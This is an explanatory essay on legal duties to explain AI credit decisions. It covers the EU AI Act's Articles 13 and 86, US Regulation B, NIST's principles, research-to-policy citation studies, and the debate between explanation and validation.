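Article 13 is one of two places where the EU's AI Act deals with explanation. It requires developers of high-risk systems, including those that assess credit, to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. The instructions for use must be correct as well as clear. These requirements help banks and their loan officers, but they don't directly help applicants who are refused credit.

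Article 86 of the EU AI Act provides a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output, so it could help a loan applicant when a loan officer made the final decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already grant the same right.

Article 86 does not expressly require accuracy, but a false account of the system's role hardly explains that role. The CJEU has also already read "meaningful" in the GDPR as requiring an account of what the company actually did. A court would therefore probably reject a plausible but false explanation under Article 86 too, though none of this settles how closely a bank's simplified explanation must match its network.

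*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It delayed the high-risk duties for some uses, including credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The amended *Article 113*, which sets the dates, applies the delay to the part of the Act that contains Article 13.

Article 86 is in a different part. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and lists the exceptions. None of them appears to cover Article 86, so the right to an explanation seems to apply already. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems are among those the EU postponed. A bank could therefore argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027. If that argument failed,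 the bank might have to explain a purchased system before its developer has any duty under Article 13 to make it interpretable.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to tell refused applicants the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. A lender cannot just say that the applicant fell short of the qualifying score. In 2024 Chung and colleagues called this the only binding American rule on explainability. They think it rules out any black-box model whose main factors the lender cannot isolate.

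A plausible but unfaithful explanation would not comply with Regulation B. If a postcode decided the refusal, "debt ratio too high" is specific, but it isn't the principal reason. Cases are harder when several explanations are faithful. On the points card, the applicant lost the most points for the debt ratio, yet SHAP ranks the late payment first. The regulation does not prescribe one way of ranking reasons. A lender with two candidate reasons can list both, but lenders generally list no more than four, and a network may use 200 features. The lender could try several methods and send whichever four reasons are least likely to cause trouble, without stating anything false.

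The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes, none of them to the duty to give reasons. But one change limits what an applicant can do with a faithful explanation, because it removes the "effects test", under which a lender could break the rules by using a criterion that looked neutral but disproportionately harmed a protected group. If a bank admits that it refused an applicant because of their postcode, and the applicant can show that the postcode rule mainly excludes one ethnic group, Regulation B no longer lets the applicant rely on that effect alone. The National Consumer Law Center argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the amendment badly weakens enforcement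 against discriminatory lending.

### NIST's four principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles for explainable AI in 2021. A system should supply reasons for its outputs, and the reasons should be meaningful to the people who receive them. They should also correctly reflect how the system produced the output, which NIST calls explanation accuracy. Finally, the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it has sufficient confidence in its output.

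"Meaningful" and "explanation accuracy" are separate principles, so a clear but false explanation of why the bank refused the loan meets the first and fails the second. But the applicant cannot enforce either principle against the bank, because the principles are voluntary.

NIST's research on explanation had limited influence even within the agency. Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023), in *Explainability in AI Policies*, compared it with the AI Risk Management Framework, the guidance NIST published for organisations in January 2023. The framework cites the research but gives only a coarse overview of the terms, without specific requirements for different users and settings.

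### What policy documents take for granted

Nannini and colleagues reviewed official communications, reports, regulations and standards issued in the EU, the US and the UK from 2018 onward. They compared what each document required of explanations with research findings. Many documents called for explainability without specifying who needed the explanation, what it was for or what kind it should be. Nannini and colleagues describe this as a reliance on "coarse notions".

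The documents also tended to treat explainability as something a developer can simply add. Nannini and colleagues object that some systems have no suitable explanation method, and that existing methods are often inconsistent, easily disturbed and unfaithful to the system they explain, as the tests of attribution methods showed. Even when a method works, a loan officer or applicant may misread the explanation. The review found that policymakers mostly valued explanation as a tool for managing risk and paid less attention to how it could help the people affected.

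One exception was *Explaining Decisions with AI*, published in 2020 by the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute. Nannini and colleagues call it the first comprehensive government report on the subject. It has separate parts for compliance teams, technical staff and managers. The review by Nannini and colleagues is out of date in places because it covers drafts of the AI Act. Members of the European Parliament had proposed a right to explanation, but the draft of November 2022 left it out. The final Act includes one in Article 86.

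Policymakers' beliefs are hard to infer from the documents they write. Officials whose strategy never mentions unfaithful explanations may not have heard of the problem, or may have expected a standards body to deal with it. Chung and colleagues favour the second reading for the AI Act, which relies on several expert bodies to set technical requirements. They take this as a tacit admission by legislators that the subject is too complex for them to handle alone.

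### Citations and borrowed verbs

If papers shape policy, one would expect policy documents to cite them. *MAIR* (2021), by researchers in Warsaw, set out to trace such links automatically. The team searched 196 policy documents from two international databases for references to any of 164,105 AI papers on a preprint server. Only 37 of the documents cited any of these papers, and together they cited 146.

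Links to research on explanation were even fewer. Seven policy documents cited 16 of the 525 papers on explainable AI that were connected to each other by citations, for a total of 23 citations. The team scored each paper's influence with PageRank, which gives a paper more credit when influential papers cite it. Nearly half of the 16 were among the 20 most influential. Together, the cited papers scored far higher than random samples of papers, drawn 10,000 times from those available when each policy document appeared.

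Policy documents therefore seem to cite well-known work, although age may explain part of the result. Older papers tend to have higher PageRank scores, and the random draws could include papers so recent that few people had had time to read them. The counts probably also miss some influence, because the search covered only one preprint server and government staff can learn about research from consultants or newspapers. They may overstate influence in other cases, because an official can add a citation to a famous paper after a policy is settled.

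The Warsaw team also recorded how often words such as "user" and "AI" occurred with "can", "must" and "shall", adjusting for how common those verbs were in each set of texts. "User" tended to occur with "can" in research papers and with "shall" in policy documents, while "AI" showed the reverse pattern. The difference is unsurprising, since researchers tend to describe what a user can do with a method, and policymakers what someone shall do for or with a user. Still, it suggests that policy documents don't simply repeat the phrasing of papers. The team calls this analysis shallow, and it did not look for mental verbs such as "considers" or "knows".

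*Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, reports that human-like wording has reached legislation, where AI tools "make" consequential decisions or perform tasks "normally requiring human intelligence". Brookings argues that such wording can hide the people who chose the data, the objective and the threshold for a decision, and can make a requirement untestable. A contract for software that can "see an apple" is less useful than one that specifies the image conditions and how many errors are acceptable. Brookings recommends using verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank", and reserving "decide" for people and institutions.

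The advice about contracts is sound however the verbs affect readers. The argument about accountability is less certain, because a law can use a human-like phrase and still name the responsible party. The GDPR refers to "automated decision-making", but it places the duties on the organisation that controls the data, and the CJEU held that Dun & Bradstreet owed CK an explanation. Brookings itself notes that many state laws already name who must test, disclose and monitor. An American bill that mentioned only what "the AI" decides would be more worrying.

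Brookings does not trace the legislative wording back to research papers. It also mentions science fiction, headlines and marketing, and a legislator could have encountered any of these first. Government can also influence researchers, as when DARPA's funding programme popularised the term "explainable AI".

Nannini and colleagues found gaps between research and policy, the Warsaw team found citations, and Brookings found human-like verbs in legislation. None of them measured whether a paper's wording changed what a policymaker believed. The closest evidence is the experiment in which mental verbs led readers to judge a farming system more aware, but those readers were online workers and volunteers. A direct test would give legislative staff two summaries of the same paper that differed only in their verbs, then ask what the system can do and who should be responsible for its mistakes. If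 their answers differed, researchers would still need to find out whether the difference lasted through expert advice, lobbying and redrafting.

### Should regulators ask for explanations or for evidence of performance?

The strongest opposition to explanation duties comes from medicine. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods cannot reassure a doctor or patient about an individual decision. A heat map may highlight part of a chest X-ray without showing what in that area affected the output, so the doctor has to guess and will tend to choose a medically sensible reason. Ghassemi and colleagues caution against requiring explanations before AI can be used in medicine. They recommend thorough validation, which means testing a system's performance on patients who were not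 in its training data, including patients at other hospitals.

The COVID-19 networks support them, since testing at new hospitals would have caught the fault even without a saliency map. Validation also measures how often the system is right about people like a given patient, which is what that patient most wants to know.

The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk is a counterexample. Testing it at more hospitals that treated such patients aggressively would have confirmed the pattern. Someone had to see the rule to realise that acting on it would be dangerous. Validation is also harder in lending, because a bank cannot fully measure its errors among refused applicants, who are the most likely to contest a decision.

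Defenders of a right to explanation argue, as the CJEU did, that people who cannot understand why a system decided against them cannot effectively express their view or contest the decision. Even if a bank proved that its network is right about 95 percent of applicants, a refused applicant would not learn from this whether the late payment on file is a clerical error. Likewise, evidence that Dun & Bradstreet's scores were accurate on average would not have shown CK why a score that indicated good credit had ended in a refusal.

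Both arguments can be right because they concern different questions. A hospital choosing a diagnostic system first needs evidence of how well it performs, and an explanation that the doctor cannot check adds little. A person with a right to contest a decision needs to know the grounds for it, even if the system performs well. An unfaithful explanation may then be worse than none, because a loan applicant may spend months disputing a debt ratio that had no effect on the refusal.

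The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale take a third position in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), arguing that people harmed by an automated decision usually want something done about it more than they want an explanation. They see promise in audits, in which outsiders study a system's inputs and outputs without having to understand its internals. An audit could compare thousands of the bank's decisions and detect discrimination that no single applicant's explanation would reveal. But it would not tell an applicant which entry to correct, so it works better as a complement to a right to explanation than as a replacement.

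### A false sense of security

Chung and colleagues fear that requirements to explain AI decisions could make AI governance worse. Laws and policies demand transparency or explanation without defining what counts as adequate, and companies are already selling immature explanation tools to customers worried about compliance. A bank may buy one to reduce its legal risk, even if the tool makes the network no safer or more accurate. The tools' methods often give erroneous, misleading or incomplete results. Regulators and the public then see an explanation for every decision and assume that someone has the system under control. Chung and colleagues call this "box-ticking", with legal thresholds replacing scientific standards.

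Nannini and colleagues describe how a company might do this without openly breaking a rule. If the law lets the company choose the explanation, the company can draw attention to the parts of a system that look acceptable, or describe the system so vaguely that the applicant learns nothing useful. It also has a motive, because a refused applicant could use a more informative explanation against it in court.

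Some of the legal premises have weakened since 2024. Chung and colleagues quoted the 2021 draft of the AI Act and wrote that the Act does not mention explainability, but the final text includes Article 86. They also relied on a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have encouraged companies to publish explanations to avoid a presumption that their system had caused a claimant's harm. The European Commission has since withdrawn that proposal. The CJEU has also strengthened the GDPR's duty by requiring companies to explain what they actually did.

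The main worry still applies after these changes, although Chung and colleagues argue for it without measuring anyone's misplaced confidence. CK's case shows how box-ticking can happen. In 2019 an Austrian federal court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her enough information. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce the decision, the city refused, saying the company had met its obligation, although the company had provided nothing further. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the federal court's decision, and most people refused a €10 phone contract would have given up long before then.

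Chung and colleagues want governments to set explicit rules that reflect what explanation methods can do. For the bank's network, a regulator could require the bank to report how often its explanations correctly predict the effect of changing an applicant's data, including results for groups such as the self-employed. The regulator would have to repeat some of those tests itself, because a bank could select favorable tests as well as favorable explanations.
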